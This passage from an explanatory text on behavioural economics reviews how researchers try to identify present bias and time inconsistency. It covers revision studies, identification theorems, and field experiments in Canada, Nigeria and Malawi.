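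It is reasonable to doubt that the office workers in Amsterdam were like this. They knew what time of day the snack would arrive, so they had some idea how hungry they would be. Their craving for fruit would also have to be five times as strong as their ordinary preference for chocolate. But this is a judgement about the strength of cravings, which can't be measured from a record of who chose what.

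### Only a reversal without exceptions

Strack and Taubinsky show that the snack study is a typical case. Suppose a person ranks a set of options in advance, and write y ≽₀ x if y ranks at least as high as x. On the day, the person is in some state ω (omega), such as hungry or busy, which occurs with probability f_ω, and x ≻_ω y means that they strictly prefer x in that state. The analyst doesn't see the state but knows exactly how often each ranking occurs, as if from infinitely many identical people. Time-consistent choices are those for which there are utilities u_ω(x) such that:

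- on the day, the person ranks the options by u_ω(x);
- in advance, the person ranks them by the average, Σ f_ω·u_ω(x).

So a time-consistent person plans by correctly averaging over what they may later want.

The main theorem concerns *single-peaked* preferences. The options lie on a line, such as the share of a job to do this week, and they get worse as one moves away from the favourite in either direction. Preferences over only two options are always single-peaked.

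**Theorem 1.** Suppose that the rankings on the day are strict and single-peaked, and that the analyst observes the whole advance ranking. Then the data are inconsistent with time-consistent choice if and only if there are two options x and y such that

y ≽₀ x, and x ≻_ω y in every state ω.

To reject time consistency, the data must show that a person ranks y at least as high as x in advance and then prefers x to y on the day every time. In the snack study, one person in five still chose the healthy snack on the day, so the study doesn't reject time consistency. If someone plans to do half a job this week, rejection requires that on the day they always want to do more than half, or always less. Strack and Taubinsky know of no revision study with such a complete reversal.

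With two options, suppose someone plans to have y but prefers x by 1 unit of utility in every state except one, which has probability f. The plan still maximizes expected utility if, in that state, y is better than x by more than (1 − f)/f. If f is 0.2, this threshold is 4, which is why a craving worth 5 was enough in the snack example. If f is 0.01, it is 99. The theorem allows preferences of any finite strength, so it holds however rare the exceptions are. A reader may find a preference of 99 much less believable than one of 4, but needs evidence from outside the rankings to justify that judgment.

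With more options, the strengths have to fit every pair at once. The proof compares the set of all utilities that fit the advance ranking with the set of all average utilities that fit the rankings on the day. If the two sets have no member in common, a plane separates them. This gives a pair of lotteries over the options, one better under every utility in the first set and the other better under every utility in the second. Let x be the option that the person ranked last in advance. If x beats some other option in every state on the day, that is a reversal without exceptions. If not, single-peakedness lets us lower x's average utility as far as we like without changing the other averages. Then x can have no weight in either lottery, so we can drop it and repeat the argument with the remaining options until only two are left.

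Other kinds of data can prove slightly more. Strack and Taubinsky give an example with six options that have no natural order and two possible states, in which no pair of options reverses in both states. But on the day, an even lottery over options 1, 3 and 5 beats an even lottery over 2, 4 and 6 in both states, while the advance ranking implies the opposite. No time-consistent person could have produced these rankings. In general, the data reject time consistency exactly when such a pair of lotteries exists. Researchers can check for one directly when three or four snacks are on offer, though Strack and Taubinsky think it is not much easier to find than a complete reversal.

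We can apply the theorem to the four people who took the $100. If Ann faced the same choice repeatedly, she would take the $100 every time, and we could reject time consistency from her record. We could not reject it from Carol's, because she gets a bill only sometimes, and if one came every time, she would have planned for it. Ben's case is less clear, because a state can be anything that alters a person's ranking, including a lasting change of mind. If Ben knew that he might become less patient, and gave proper weight to what he would then want, his choices would count as time-consistent.

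Even a complete reversal wouldn't establish present bias. The definition of time consistency requires people to be right about the odds, so someone who always underestimates how long a job will take also violates it. Someone who finds it unpleasant to resist temptation, as in Gul and Pesendorfer's model, can violate it too.

All this matters only if people face shocks between planning and choosing. Without shocks, revisions would reflect stable differences between people, and the same people should revise in the same way on a second occasion. In a food-delivery study by Sally Sadoff, Anya Samek and Charles Sprenger, the correlation between people's revisions on the two occasions was between 0.2 and 0.33, so stable differences account for about 4 to 11 per cent of the variation in revisions. For an experiment on effort by Ned Augenblick, Muriel Niederle and Sprenger, Strack and Taubinsky calculate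 a correlation of −0.08 and estimate that stable differences account for no more than about 2 per cent. Careless answers are probably not the cause, since people's revised choices stayed close to their original ones. These low correlations do not show that β equals 1, because a β of 0.9 shared by everyone would shift the average revision without producing any correlation.

Reversals in published revision studies mostly go towards the more immediately gratifying option, and Strack and Taubinsky think this is unlikely to be only coincidence or selective reporting. The studies make present bias more probable, but they can't show how large it is without further assumptions.

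### One set of choices, many values of β

The size is a problem even when the researcher knows much more. Suppose someone divides a job between two weeks. Doing a share x this week costs θ₁·x^γ, and doing the rest next week costs θ₂·(1 − x)^γ. Here θ₁ and θ₂ (theta) measure how hard it is to work in each week, and γ (gamma) measures how fast the cost rises with the amount of work. In advance, the person chooses an equal split. When the first week comes, they do 45 per cent of the job on average, with a standard deviation of 12 percentage points. Strack and Taubinsky chose the averages to resemble the results of the effort experiment, and they assume the analyst knows γ.

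The best choice on the day satisfies

(γ − 1)·log(x/(1 − x)) = log(expected θ₂/θ₁) + log β

so, averaging over many such choices,

log β = (γ − 1)·m − average of log(expected θ₂/θ₁)

Here m is the average of log(x/(1 − x)), about −0.2. The last term is a problem because the analyst never observes how hard the weeks were. The equal split in the plan shows only that the person expected the two weeks to be equally hard on average. This doesn't imply that the last term is zero, because the average of a logarithm is lower than the logarithm of the average.

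Suppose that the person learns only how hard this week is. Difficulty in this example has a skewed distribution, in which most weeks are a bit easier than average and a few are terrible. On a typical day, then, a time-consistent person would do more than half of the job. People who do only 45 per cent must be more biased than they look. If they learn only how hard next week will be, the argument goes the other way. Next week usually turns out easier than average, which is a good reason to leave more work for it, so less of the delay is due to bias. The two formulas are

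this week only: log β = (γ − 1)·m − ½(γ − 1)²·v

next week only: log β = (γ − 1)·m + ½(γ − 1)²·v

where v, about 0.25, is the variance of log(x/(1 − x)). The table gives β under these and other assumptions, all of which fit the observed choices perfectly.

| What the person learns between plan and choice | β if γ = 2 | β if γ = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| How hard both weeks are, each independent and equally uncertain | 0.82 | 0.67 |
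| Only how hard next week is | 0.93 | 1.11 |
| Only how hard this week is | 0.72 | 0.41 |
| How hard this week is; if it is twice as hard, next week is about 1.4 times as hard | 0.56 | 0.15 |
| How hard this week is; if it is twice as hard, next week is about 2.8 times as hard | 1.53 | 8.17 |

The formulas in the appendix to Strack and Taubinsky's 2026 article reproduce every figure when m is −0.2 and v is 0.25. The usual regression in this literature corresponds to the top row. Other rows have values above and below that row's, so it is neither a bound nor a cautious middle estimate.

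A β of 8.17 would mean that the person cares eight times as much about next week as about this one, which is implausible. An analyst could reject the bottom row because hard weeks are seldom followed by much harder ones. The remaining rows still range from 0.15, which is extreme present bias, to 1.11, which is a slight bias in favour of the future. An analyst could narrow the range further by asking people what they had learned since making the plan, but most revision studies don't record this.

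### Pricing the options in later money

The snack rankings couldn't reject time consistency because they didn't show how strongly people preferred one snack to another. Strack and Taubinsky show that researchers can identify time inconsistency if they "price out" people's preferences by measuring how much of something else people would give up to get the option they prefer. The thing they give up should have a value to them that doesn't change between the plan and the day. Money paid much later is a good candidate.

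In their example, someone chooses between the two snacks and also states the most they would pay, out of money due at a later date, to get the one they prefer. In advance, they would pay $1 to have the healthy snack. On the day, they would pay $1 for the unhealthy snack with probability 0.8 and $5 for the healthy one with probability 0.2. The average price for the healthy snack on the day is then

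0.2 × $5 − 0.8 × $1 = $0.20

A time-consistent person who valued the snacks this way would have offered $0.20 in advance, not $1. The choices between snacks made by the person who offered $1 match those of someone in the uncertain 38 per cent of the imaginary population. Only the prices show that this person valued the healthy snack more when it was a week away.

The same method gives an estimate of β if the whole cost or benefit of the priced option falls on the day. An hour of dull work is a good example. Let c be how unpleasant the work turns out to be, measured in dollars, and suppose payment comes later still. In advance, the work and the payment are both in the future, so β multiplies both and cancels out. The lowest payment the person will accept is the average of c. On the day the work is immediate and only the payment is in the future, so they accept a payment P only if β·P is at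 least c. The lowest payment they will accept is therefore c/β. Averaging over many days gives

β = (payment demanded in advance) / (average payment demanded on the day)

Suppose someone asks in advance for $9. On the day, they ask for $8 if the week is easy and $12 if it is hard, and the two are equally likely. The average is $10, so β is 0.9. An analyst who ignored the shocks would calculate a separate β for each case, 9/8 = 1.125 in the easy week and 9/12 = 0.75 in the hard one, and might take their average, 0.94, which is too high. The correct method is to average the inverses of the two estimates and then invert the result, which gives 0.9. If β differs between people, averaging the inverses gives the average of 1/β.

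We can't calculate β from the snack prices in this way. Dividing $1 by $0.20 gives 5, which is evidence of inconsistency but not a measure of present bias. The healthy snack is less pleasant now and better for you later, so the reversal depends both on β and on how much of the difference between the snacks is immediate, and prices alone don't separate the two.

The method needs several other assumptions:

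- People value the work and the money separately, so that a bad day at work doesn't change what a dollar is worth.
- For every option, some amount of money makes the person indifferent, and the study offers amounts large enough to find it.
- The analyst knows how the value of money rises with the amount. For small sums it is reasonable to treat it as proportional, and otherwise choices between lotteries can reveal it.
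- Nothing the person learns between the two dates changes what the later money is worth to them.
- People are right on average about how unpleasant the work will be. Someone who is always too optimistic will ask for more on the day and look present-biased.

The fourth assumption is the most demanding. It fails if the sums are large and the person may run short of money, as Carol did. It is more believable if the payment is small and a long way off. The later good could also be effort a year from now instead of money, since people learn little in a week about how busy they will be in a year.

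If the value of the later good can also change, the data give only a range for β. In a version of the model where shocks multiply the value of both work and money, β can be anything between the smallest and largest of the separate estimates, which is 0.75 to 1.125 in the example above. Strack and Taubinsky do the same calculation for the effort experiment, where people divided work between two nearby weeks, so shocks could affect both. Even after they drop the highest and lowest 10 per cent of the individual estimates, the range is 0.66 to 1.12. Knowing who chose to restrict their own later choices doesn't narrow the range to a single value.

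### Behaviour without a recorded plan

Outside experiments, researchers usually see only what people did. Economists often analyse such records with a *dynamic discrete choice* model, in which a person repeatedly picks one of a few actions, and each action affects today's payoff and the situation they will face tomorrow. John Rust's 1987 study of when a bus company replaced its engines is the standard example. The analyst sees the situation, such as an engine's mileage, and the action, but not the payoffs or the passing influences that make people in the same situation act differently.

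The discount factor can't be recovered from such data alone. Suppose people decide whether to take a training course that costs them c now and is worth 10 to them next year. In the usual version of the model, the log odds of enrolling are

log(share who enrol / share who don't) = −c + δ × 10

If half of them enrol, the log odds are 0 and c equals 10δ. A patient person (δ = 0.9) who finds the course a burden of 9 then behaves exactly like an impatient one (δ = 0.5) who finds it a burden of 5. More data of the same kind would give a more precise enrolment rate, but would not distinguish between the pairs of c and δ that fit it. Thierry Magnac and David Thesmar proved a general version of this result in 2002, building on work by Rust. Even if the analyst knows the distribution of the passing influences and the payoff from one of the actions, any discount factor will fit the data if the payoffs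 from the other actions are adjusted to match.

One remedy is an *exclusion restriction*, an assumption that something affects future payoffs but not the current one. Suppose the course has the same burden c in two towns, but is worth 10 in one and 12 in the other because wages differ. If half of the people enrol in the first town and 86 per cent in the second, the log odds differ by 1.8. The burden drops out of this difference, so δ = 1.8/2 = 0.9. But if courses are also harder in the town with higher wages, the estimate is wrong, and we can't detect the error from the two towns' enrolment rates.

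To separate β from δ, the analyst needs to see how people respond to payoffs at different delays. If variation between towns gives a weight of 0.63 for a benefit one year away (βδ) and 0.567 for a benefit two years away (βδ²), δ is 0.567/0.63 = 0.9 and β is 0.63/0.9 = 0.7. But if each weight could be off by just 0.05, β could be anywhere from about 0.55 to 0.89.

This arithmetic treats later behaviour as fixed. In a full model, today's choice also depends on how well people foresee their own bias, so there is another unknown to estimate. Hanming Fang and Yang Wang argued in 2015 that exclusion restrictions are generally enough to identify all three unknowns, and estimated them from women's decisions about mammograms. Jaap Abbring and Øystein Daljord later showed that Fang and Wang's definition of "generally" was so loose that it included models whose parameters the data cannot determine.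 With Fedor Iskhakov, they studied sophisticated people, who fully foresee their own bias, and reduced the problem to a set of polynomial equations in β and δ. These equations usually determine the two parameters, but the estimates are imprecise because exclusion restrictions provide little information about preference reversals, the distinctive sign of present bias.

### When people finish a task

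Leaving things until the deadline looks like a clear everyday sign of present bias. Heidhues and Strack (2019), in *Identifying Present-Bias from the Timing of Choices*, ask whether an analyst can infer time preferences from when people complete a task. In their model, people decide each day whether to do the task or put it off. The analyst doesn't see the task's costs and benefits, but knows that the net benefit varies independently from day to day and that its distribution never changes. These assumptions rule out many cases, such as tasks that get steadily harder.

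Suppose a form is due tomorrow, and nine people in ten leave it until then. The form takes one hour on a good day, which happens one day in ten, and three hours on any other day. Someone who waits can therefore expect to spend 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 3 = 2.8 hours on it. Because 2.8 is between 1 and 3, people with no present bias would fill it in today only if today is a good day. That is one person in ten, as observed. People with present bias, with a β of 0.7, would behave the same way, since tomorrow's work would feel like 0.7 × 2.8 = 1.96 hours, which is also between 1 and 3.

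The analyst could tell the two apart if they knew how the time the form takes varies from day to day. Suppose it takes one hour on 10 per cent of days, an hour and a half on 45 per cent and two and a half hours on the remaining 45 per cent, an average of 1.9 hours. Without present bias, 55 per cent of people would fill it in today. With a β of 0.7, the average of 1.9 hours tomorrow would feel like 1.33 hours today, and only 10 per cent would fill it in.

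Heidhues and Strack prove that this holds in general. The model's one firm prediction is that people who haven't yet done the task become more likely to do it as the deadline approaches, with or without present bias. For any such rising pattern, and any β and δ, some distribution of costs and benefits would lead a fully naive or a sophisticated person to produce it. Even fixing δ in advance doesn't help identify β. A rush at the deadline is therefore no evidence of present bias unless the researcher also knows something about the task.

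### Tests on spending records

*Revealed-preference tests* check whether any utility function, together with some β and δ, could have produced a given set of choices. They don't assume a particular utility function or estimate β. *Revealed Preferences for Dynamically Inconsistent Models* (Echenique and Tserenjigmid, 2023) describes the basic obstacle, which is that people's actions don't reveal the plans they abandon.

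Laura Blow, Martin Browning and Ian Crawford proposed such a test in 2021, for records of household spending. In a version with three periods, let x₁, x₂ and x₃ be a household's spending, r₁ and r₂ the interest rates between the periods, and u′ the extra utility from another dollar of spending, which falls as spending rises. If the household is sophisticated, its choices satisfy

u′(x₁)/u′(x₂) = (1 + r₁)·δ·[1 − (1 − β)·μ₂]

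u′(x₂)/u′(x₃) = (1 + r₂)·δ·β

where μ₂ (mu), which lies between 0 and 1, is the part of an extra dollar of wealth that the household would spend in period 2. The woman who spent 60, 40 and 20 of her $120 fits both equations. Her interest rate was zero, δ was 1 and β was 1/2, and in period 2 she spent two thirds of what she had left. With logarithmic utility the left-hand sides are 40/60 and 20/40, and the right-hand sides are 1 − ½ × ⅔ and ½.

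Suppose the interest rate is constant. If β equals 1, the right-hand sides of the two equations are the same, so spending must rise throughout, fall throughout or stay level. If β is below 1, the right-hand side of the first equation is larger than that of the second. Spending can then rise and later fall, which exponential discounting rules out, but it can't fall and later rise. A dip in the middle is therefore inconsistent with both models, while a peak in the middle is inconsistent only with the exponential one. The test assumes that tastes don't change, though, so a peak could also come from a one-time expense such as a wedding.

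Echenique and Tserenjigmid show that the test is too lenient. Blow, Browning and Crawford let μ₂ take any value between 0 and 1, whereas in the model it depends on the shape of the utility function. The equations are also only first-order conditions, which establish that no small change would improve the plan. That guarantees the best plan for an exponential discounter but not for a present-biased household, because the period-2 self's reaction can make a large change better even when no small one is. Some spending records therefore pass the test although no sophisticated quasi-hyperbolic household could have produced them. This leniency may account for some of the quasi-hyperbolic model's advantage over exponential discounting in explaining Blow, Browning and Crawford's data. Echenique and Tserenjigmid still regard the test as clear progress, and they have no exact replacement for data with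 a single record per household.

Models of present bias have exact testable conditions, for both naive and sophisticated people, when the analyst sees the same person choose from several different sets of options. The conditions resemble the standard one for rational choice, that no chain of revealed preferences may lead back to its starting point. O'Donoghue and Rabin's student, who must miss one of four weekly films worth 3, 5, 8 and 13 to write a report, illustrates why several sets help. The sophisticated student, who counts future losses at half their value (β = 1/2), writes the report in week 2. Suppose the deadline moves forward a week, so he must miss one of the first three films. In week 2 he would then put the report off, since losing 5 now is worse than half of 8. He foresees this in week 1 and writes the report at once, since losing 3 now is better than half of 8. He has chosen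 week 1 over week 2 with the short deadline and week 2 over week 1 with the long one. No fixed ranking of the weeks allows both, and the analyst can see this without knowing his plans or what the films are worth to him.

This test doesn't detect the naive student. With either deadline, he puts the report off until the last possible week. Someone who doesn't know the value of the films could take this for a preference for working late. The evidence against the sophisticated student also depends on his circumstances being the same both times. If he had a cold in week 1 when he had the longer deadline, that would also explain the delay. Echenique and Tserenjigmid think their conditions suit laboratory experiments better than survey data, because the conditions require repeated choices by the same person.

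## Experiments that ask the same question twice

Most revision studies record two choices, the plan and the revision. Halevy added a third question so that he could test stationarity, time invariance and time consistency in the same people. His subjects were first-year economics students at the University of British Columbia. They had to attend weekly tutorials, so they could collect money at a later session without making an extra trip.

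### Three lists and three switching points

In week 0, each student filled in a list of twelve choices between $100 that day and an amount a week later, which rose from $99 on the first line to $110 on the last. People usually take the $100 on the early lines and switch to waiting further down. The amount at which they switch, s₁, is roughly the least they will accept to wait. A second list offered $100 in week 4 against the same amounts in week 5, and its switching point is s₂. In week 4, the students filled in the second list again, now that its $100 was immediate, which gave s₃. Halevy also used lists with a sooner payment of $10.

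Answers are stationary if s₁ = s₂, time-invariant if s₁ = s₃, and time-consistent if s₂ = s₃. The table shows how the four people who took the $100 would have answered, assuming they take the sooner payment when two options are equally good. Halevy recorded anyone who refused even $110 as switching at $111.

| | s₁ (week 0, now or in a week) | s₂ (week 0, week 4 or 5) | s₃ (week 4, now or in a week) |
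|---|---|---|---|
| Ann (present bias) | 111 | 101 | 111 |
| Ben (lasting change) | 106 | 106 | 111 |
| Carol (bill) | 101 | 101 | 111 |
| Dan (news) | 101 | 101 | 111 |

The lists distinguish Ann from the others, but Ben, Carol and Dan all give two matching answers in week 0 and a different one in week 4. Halevy didn't ask the question about weeks 8 and 9 that would have distinguished Ben from Carol and Dan.

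Halevy also had to decide which of the two answers about weeks 4 and 5 to pay out. If he paid for both, a student could take the early money once and the late money once, just to spread the income. If students knew that only the second answer counted, they would have no reason to think about the first. In the main experiment, he told them at the outset that a coin toss would decide between the two. But a student could then give the same answer twice to be sure of getting it, and would look time-consistent. So he also ran a robustness treatment, in which the second session came after five weeks. He told students that there would be a second part but not what it was, and paid them according to their second answers alone.

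In the main experiment, 149 students began and 130 finished. Halevy excluded ten who switched back and forth and three who always chose the later payment, even when it was smaller, leaving 117. The robustness treatment began with 72 students and ended with 59.

On average, the students showed almost no present bias. In the main experiment, the mean switching points were $103.68 for s₁, $104.21 for s₂ and $104.92 for s₃. If we treat dollars as utility, someone who is indifferent on the first list satisfies 100 = βδ·s₁, and on the second list 100 = δ·s₂. Dividing one by the other gives

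β = s₂/s₁

This is 1.005 in the main experiment and 0.999 in the robustness treatment. The ratio that uses the second session, s₂/s₃, is 0.993 and 0.988, a drift towards immediate money of about one per cent. Halevy found that the difference between s₂ and s₃ fell just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance in both versions. The difference between s₁ and s₃ was significant in both, with the students less willing to wait a week than they were at the start.

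Students varied a lot around these averages. This table groups them by pattern, using the $100 lists and counting answers as the same only if they match to the dollar.

| Pattern | Who would answer like this | Main (117) | Robustness (59) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three equal | Someone with steady preferences and no surprises | 41 (35%) | 22 (37%) |
| s₁ = s₃, s₂ different | Ann | 12 (10%) | 6 (10%) |
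| s₁ = s₂, s₃ different | Ben, Carol, Dan | 25 (21%) | 12 (20%) |
| s₂ = s₃, s₁ different | Someone who distrusts the experimenter at first | 15 (13%) | 3 (5%) |
| All three different | Someone with several of these influences, or careless answers | 24 (21%) | 16 (27%) |

Only three of the twelve students in the second row of the main experiment were present-biased. The other nine were more patient about immediate money than about money a month away. In the robustness treatment, five of the six were present-biased.

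Time-consistent participants (the first and fourth rows) made up 48 per cent of the main group and 42 per cent of the other. If we ignore differences of a dollar, the figures rise to 60 and 56 per cent. Of the time-inconsistent students in the main experiment, 41 per cent had given stationary answers in week 0, or 51 per cent if we ignore differences of a dollar. An experiment that stopped after week 0 would have classified these students as time-consistent.

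The count of three students out of 117 understates how common present bias is, because someone with Ann's β who also had an expensive month would have three different switching points and fall into the last row. We could instead count everyone who, in week 0, was less patient about immediate money than about distant money. That gives 37 students, 22 in the main experiment and 15 in the robustness treatment, but another 39 were more patient about immediate money. Careless answers would produce about equal numbers of errors in each direction, so the first session alone shows no sign of a general bias towards the present.

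Of the 61 inconsistent students in the main experiment, 37 moved towards the immediate payment, as did 22 of the 34 in the robustness treatment. Halevy notes that neither split differs reliably from 50–50. Together, though, 59 of the 95 moved that way, and a split that uneven would occur by chance only about two times in a hundred. This suggests a weak drift towards immediate money, although pooling two experiments with different payment rules after seeing the results is not a clean test.

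### Distrust and empty pockets

Halevy offers two explanations for answers that change without present bias. The first is distrust of delayed payments, as in the earlier example of the wary student, which could account for eight of the 15 students in the fourth row of the main experiment. The second concerns the other seven, who were less patient about weeks 4 and 5 than about the present. Halevy suggests that they expected to miss tutorials towards the end of term.

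Halevy's *Supplement to “Time Consistency”* (2015) provides some evidence about distrust. It reports an earlier experiment from 2009 with only $10 at stake, in which four of the 28 students in the first wave fell into the fourth row, and none of the 30 in the second. Halevy attributed the difference to growing trust, so for the main experiment he posted the consent form 48 hours ahead to establish trust from the start. The fourth-row pattern then occurred in 14 per cent of the first wave and 12 per cent of the second, although the second wave had seen some of the first collect their money. Distrust may therefore explain some of these cases, but probably not all of them.

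The other explanation is a shortage of cash. In the main experiment, 25 students refused even $110 a week later in at least one of the two sessions where the $100 was immediate. Only four of the 25 gave the same answers in both sessions, and 18 were among the 37 students whose revisions moved towards immediate money. Ann would have been in this group, since she turns down the $110 in both sessions, but only one of the 25 was, like her, time-invariant but not stationary. Most of them behaved as if they were short of money on one date and not on the other.

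Removing these 25 raises the share of time-consistent students to 55 per cent, but 15 of the 53 remaining students with stationary answers still changed their minds by week 4. The bigger difficulty is that Halevy had no record of the students' bank balances and inferred the cash shortage from the same choices he wanted to explain.

### Farmers whose finances the researchers could see

In *Be patient when measuring hyperbolic discounting* (2017), Janssens, Kramer and Swart report a similar test with farming households in Kwara State, Nigeria, whom a research team was already interviewing every week about health and money. Participants divided ten vouchers between a sooner date and one a month later. A later voucher was always worth 200 naira, and a sooner one was worth 200, 150, 120 or 100. Participants could earn at most about three days' wages. In the first round, they divided vouchers between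 tomorrow and a month from now, and between two and three months from now. Two months later, interviewers came back unexpectedly, showed people their earlier allocation for the second pair of dates, and let them change it.

Of the 240 people who made all three decisions, 37 per cent gave the same answer each time. Another 19 per cent violated only stationarity, 20 per cent violated only time consistency, and 24 per cent violated both. These shares are close to Halevy's, even though the subjects, stakes and method differed.

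A present-biased person should violate both properties, each time in favour of sooner money. Only 10.4 per cent of the participants did, and even this figure probably overstates the bias. In the first round, 24.6 per cent leaned towards sooner money when the dates were close, and 31.7 per cent revised towards it in the second round. If the two were independent, 7.8 per cent of people (0.246 × 0.317) would do both by chance. Both comparisons also use the same answer, the plan for months two and three, so anyone who carelessly put too many vouchers on the later date in that plan would look present-biased in both.

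Janssens and colleagues tested the cash explanation directly. They classed people as constrained if they would have struggled to raise 20,000 naira in an emergency and their household's wealth had fallen by more than 80 per cent between the rounds. Of these people, 47 per cent gave stationary answers in the first round and then moved vouchers to the sooner date in the second, as Carol would, compared with 18 per cent of everyone else. The losses were not randomly assigned, so the constrained people may have differed in other ways. But a lasting present bias does not explain the gap well, because it should have shown up in the first round too.

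One weakness of the study as a test of the quasi-hyperbolic model is that the earliest voucher paid out the next day, to avoid the expense and distrust that come with same-day payment. If β applies to everything after today, it discounts both payments equally and has no effect on the choice. Janssens and colleagues acknowledge this and assume that people treat tomorrow as part of an extended present. Someone whose present lasts only a few hours would have appeared perfectly consistent, even if they were present-biased.

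The same limitation affects a larger experiment in Malawi. *Revising Commitments* (Giné, Goldberg and colleagues, 2016) reports interviews with 2,142 husbands and wives in tobacco-farming households during the lean season before harvest. Each person divided 2,000 kwacha, about a month's wages, between two dates thirty days apart, at rates of return from 10 to 100 per cent. In one set of choices the earlier date was the next day, and in another it was 61 days later. Between two and 16 days before day 61, the researchers revisited some households without warning, laid out the original allocation in beans on two dishes, and offered the person another 20 beans to divide as they liked.

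Of the 661 people who faced this second choice, 65 per cent changed their allocation. Among those who revised, 52 per cent moved money to the sooner date and 48 per cent to the later one. The moves to the sooner date tended to be bigger. About 26 per cent of them shifted at least half of the beans, compared with 16 per cent of the moves to the later date.

Some of these changes could be plain confusion. If the return on waiting rises, a person who understands the choice should choose to receive more on the later date. The farmers' choices fitted this rule in 81 per cent of comparisons, while random choices would have fitted it in 57 per cent. Confusion can also make two signs of present bias agree by chance. Suppose someone answers at random and happens to put 1,000 kwacha on the sooner date when the dates are close and 600 when they are distant. This person looks present-biased. When the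 researchers return and ask about the distant dates again, a new random answer will probably be above 600, simply because 600 was a low draw, and so the person also seems to give in to temptation. Giné and colleagues avoided this problem by measuring each person's bias only from choices at the four rates of return other than the one used in the revised choice.

Two results remained. People whose earlier choices were one standard deviation more present-biased moved about 60 of the 2,000 kwacha (3 per cent) more towards the sooner date. The researchers chose the date of each revisit at random, and people visited within six days of the first payment moved about 125 kwacha (6 per cent) more towards that payment than people visited earlier.

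The second result is the stronger of the two, because randomly chosen dates can't depend on anyone's character or circumstances. But households visited late had also had longer to run down their stores, so some of them may have needed the money more. The first result held only for people who did not react much more strongly to the rate of return on the distant dates than on the near ones. Giné and colleagues treat a stronger reaction as a sign that the value of extra money changes with the season, which can make someone look present-biased when they are not.

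One study found no reliable link between revisions and a death in the family, a shortfall in income, or a low score on tests of financial skill. Its estimates for deaths and income shortfalls were too imprecise to rule out a large effect, partly because only about 2 per cent of households had a death. A Nigerian study, which measured the loss of wealth itself, had a better chance of detecting an effect of money trouble. The two studies therefore don't contradict each other. A shortage of cash can cause many of the revisions in a population while a modest present bias shifts the average choice toward the present.

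### Whether measured patience stays the same

Ben's explanation requires patience to change. The main evidence that it usually doesn't comes from Stephan Meier and Charles Sprenger's *Temporal Stability of Time Preferences* (2015), in which low-income tax filers in the United States faced the same kinds of choices, for real money, in two successive years. Their average answers barely changed. Some individuals' answers changed, but according to Janssens and colleagues' account of the study, random noise was enough to explain this. Halevy regards the amount of individual instability as comparable to what he found in his own study, though Meier and Sprenger did not use immediate payments.

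Erin Krupka and Melvin Stephens (2013) found evidence on the other side. During a period of high inflation, people's stated impatience moved with the inflation rate and with their household income. Their data came from hypothetical questions. Even if the answers are accurate, people may want money sooner when prices are rising fast because later money will buy less, not because they have become less patient. So we have fairly good evidence that *measured* patience changes over a month or a year, but very little that a person's underlying patience does.

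In most of these experiments, people learn only at the last minute that they can change their plans. Casari and Dragone (2015), in *Choice reversal without temptation*, instead asked people for a plan and tracked how they carried it out over several dates. Many reversed their choices, and many wanted to keep their options open. They conclude that impatience and present bias alone can't explain this behaviour. We would expect people to want flexibility if they know that they might get a bill or a piece of news. A sophisticated person with Ann's problem and no uncertainty would want to restrict their options.

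### Transcription, Tetris and groceries

Experiments that use work or food avoid some of the problems of measuring time preferences with money. In *Working over Time* (2015), Ned Augenblick, Muriel Niederle and Charles Sprenger had Berkeley students divide tedious transcription and Tetris-like tasks between two dates a week apart, first in advance and again on the earlier date. The researchers varied the exchange rate, so that putting off one task could mean doing more or less than one task later. A companion experiment used money.

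When the day came, people did less work than they had planned. Estimates of β were about 0.9 for work and 0.97 for money. A β of 0.9 means that people give a task due now as much weight as 1.1 equally unpleasant tasks due next week.

The estimate of β for work depends on γ, the rate at which work becomes more unpleasant as it piles up. In Strack and Taubinsky's simplified version, the standard regression gives a β of 0.82 if γ is 2. If γ is 1.6, the same behaviour gives log β = 0.6 × (−0.2) = −0.12, so β is about 0.89. Researchers can estimate γ from the exchange rates, but any error in γ carries over to the estimate of β.

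Halevy doubts that the contrast between work and money is real. The students made their plans in the laboratory and their later decisions about work online, so both the setting and the date changed. The early and late decisions also had unequal chances of counting, and other research has found that people divide things differently when the odds differ. Augenblick, Niederle and Sprenger ran a replication with equal odds. According to Halevy, the gap between planned and later work was then statistically significant only at high interest rates, which he finds hard to reconcile with their model. People may still be present-biased about work, but his objections weaken the case that they are much more biased about work than about money.

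Replication wouldn't fix the separate problem of unobserved shocks. The published estimate of β lies near the middle of the range that Strack and Taubinsky calculated for these data, 0.66 to 1.12, but that range also includes 1, which would mean no present bias. Augenblick, Niederle and Sprenger considered one kind of shock, uncertainty that affects the difficulty of both weeks equally, and concluded that it would push their estimate up a little. If so, present bias would be slightly stronger than estimated, but other kinds of shock can push the estimate either way.

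Augenblick and Matthew Rabin's *An Experiment on Time Preference and Misprediction in Unpleasant Tasks* (2019) is less exposed to this problem. Participants said how much transcription they would do at different wages, sometimes immediately and sometimes on a future date, and their pay arrived later in either case. This applies the pricing method, with later pay as the stable good. The estimate of β was about 0.83, so people needed about 20 per cent more pay to do a task immediately than on a future date.

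Strack and Taubinsky think the assumptions behind this estimate are plausible. Optimism is the hardest alternative to exclude, because someone with no present bias who expected each task to be 17 per cent less unpleasant than it was would give exactly the same answers as someone with a β of 0.83. The design does rule out ordinary good and bad days as the explanation for the whole pattern.

Sally Sadoff, Anya Samek and Charles Sprenger studied the question using home grocery deliveries in two low-income US neighbourhoods. Customers chose a basket in advance and could exchange items when it arrived. As with the Amsterdam snacks, they tended to replace healthier food with less healthy food. The size of the switch doesn't translate directly into β, for the same reason the snack prices didn't.

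Strack and Taubinsky estimate that stable differences between people account for 4 to 11 per cent of the variation in revisions in the food experiment and at most 2 per cent in the 2015 work experiment. They square the correlation between two occasions, which gives the share of the variation in the second revision that one could predict from the first. If each revision is a mixture of a fixed personal tendency and independent noise, squaring understates the role of stable differences, and the share due to the fixed tendency is the correlation itself, or 20 to 33 per cent for food. Either way, most of the variation in food revisions came from something that did not last from one delivery to the next. In the work experiment, the correlation was slightly negative, so neither calculation gives evidence of a meaningful stable difference.

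### Where the average stands

Studies of choices about money differ on how common present bias is. In Halevy's list of studies, the share of people who were less patient about the near future than the distant future ranged from 17 to 54 per cent. Two studies that followed people over time found little or no support for present bias. In most of the listed studies, people answered all the questions on a single day, so these studies tested stationarity and not whether anyone broke a plan.

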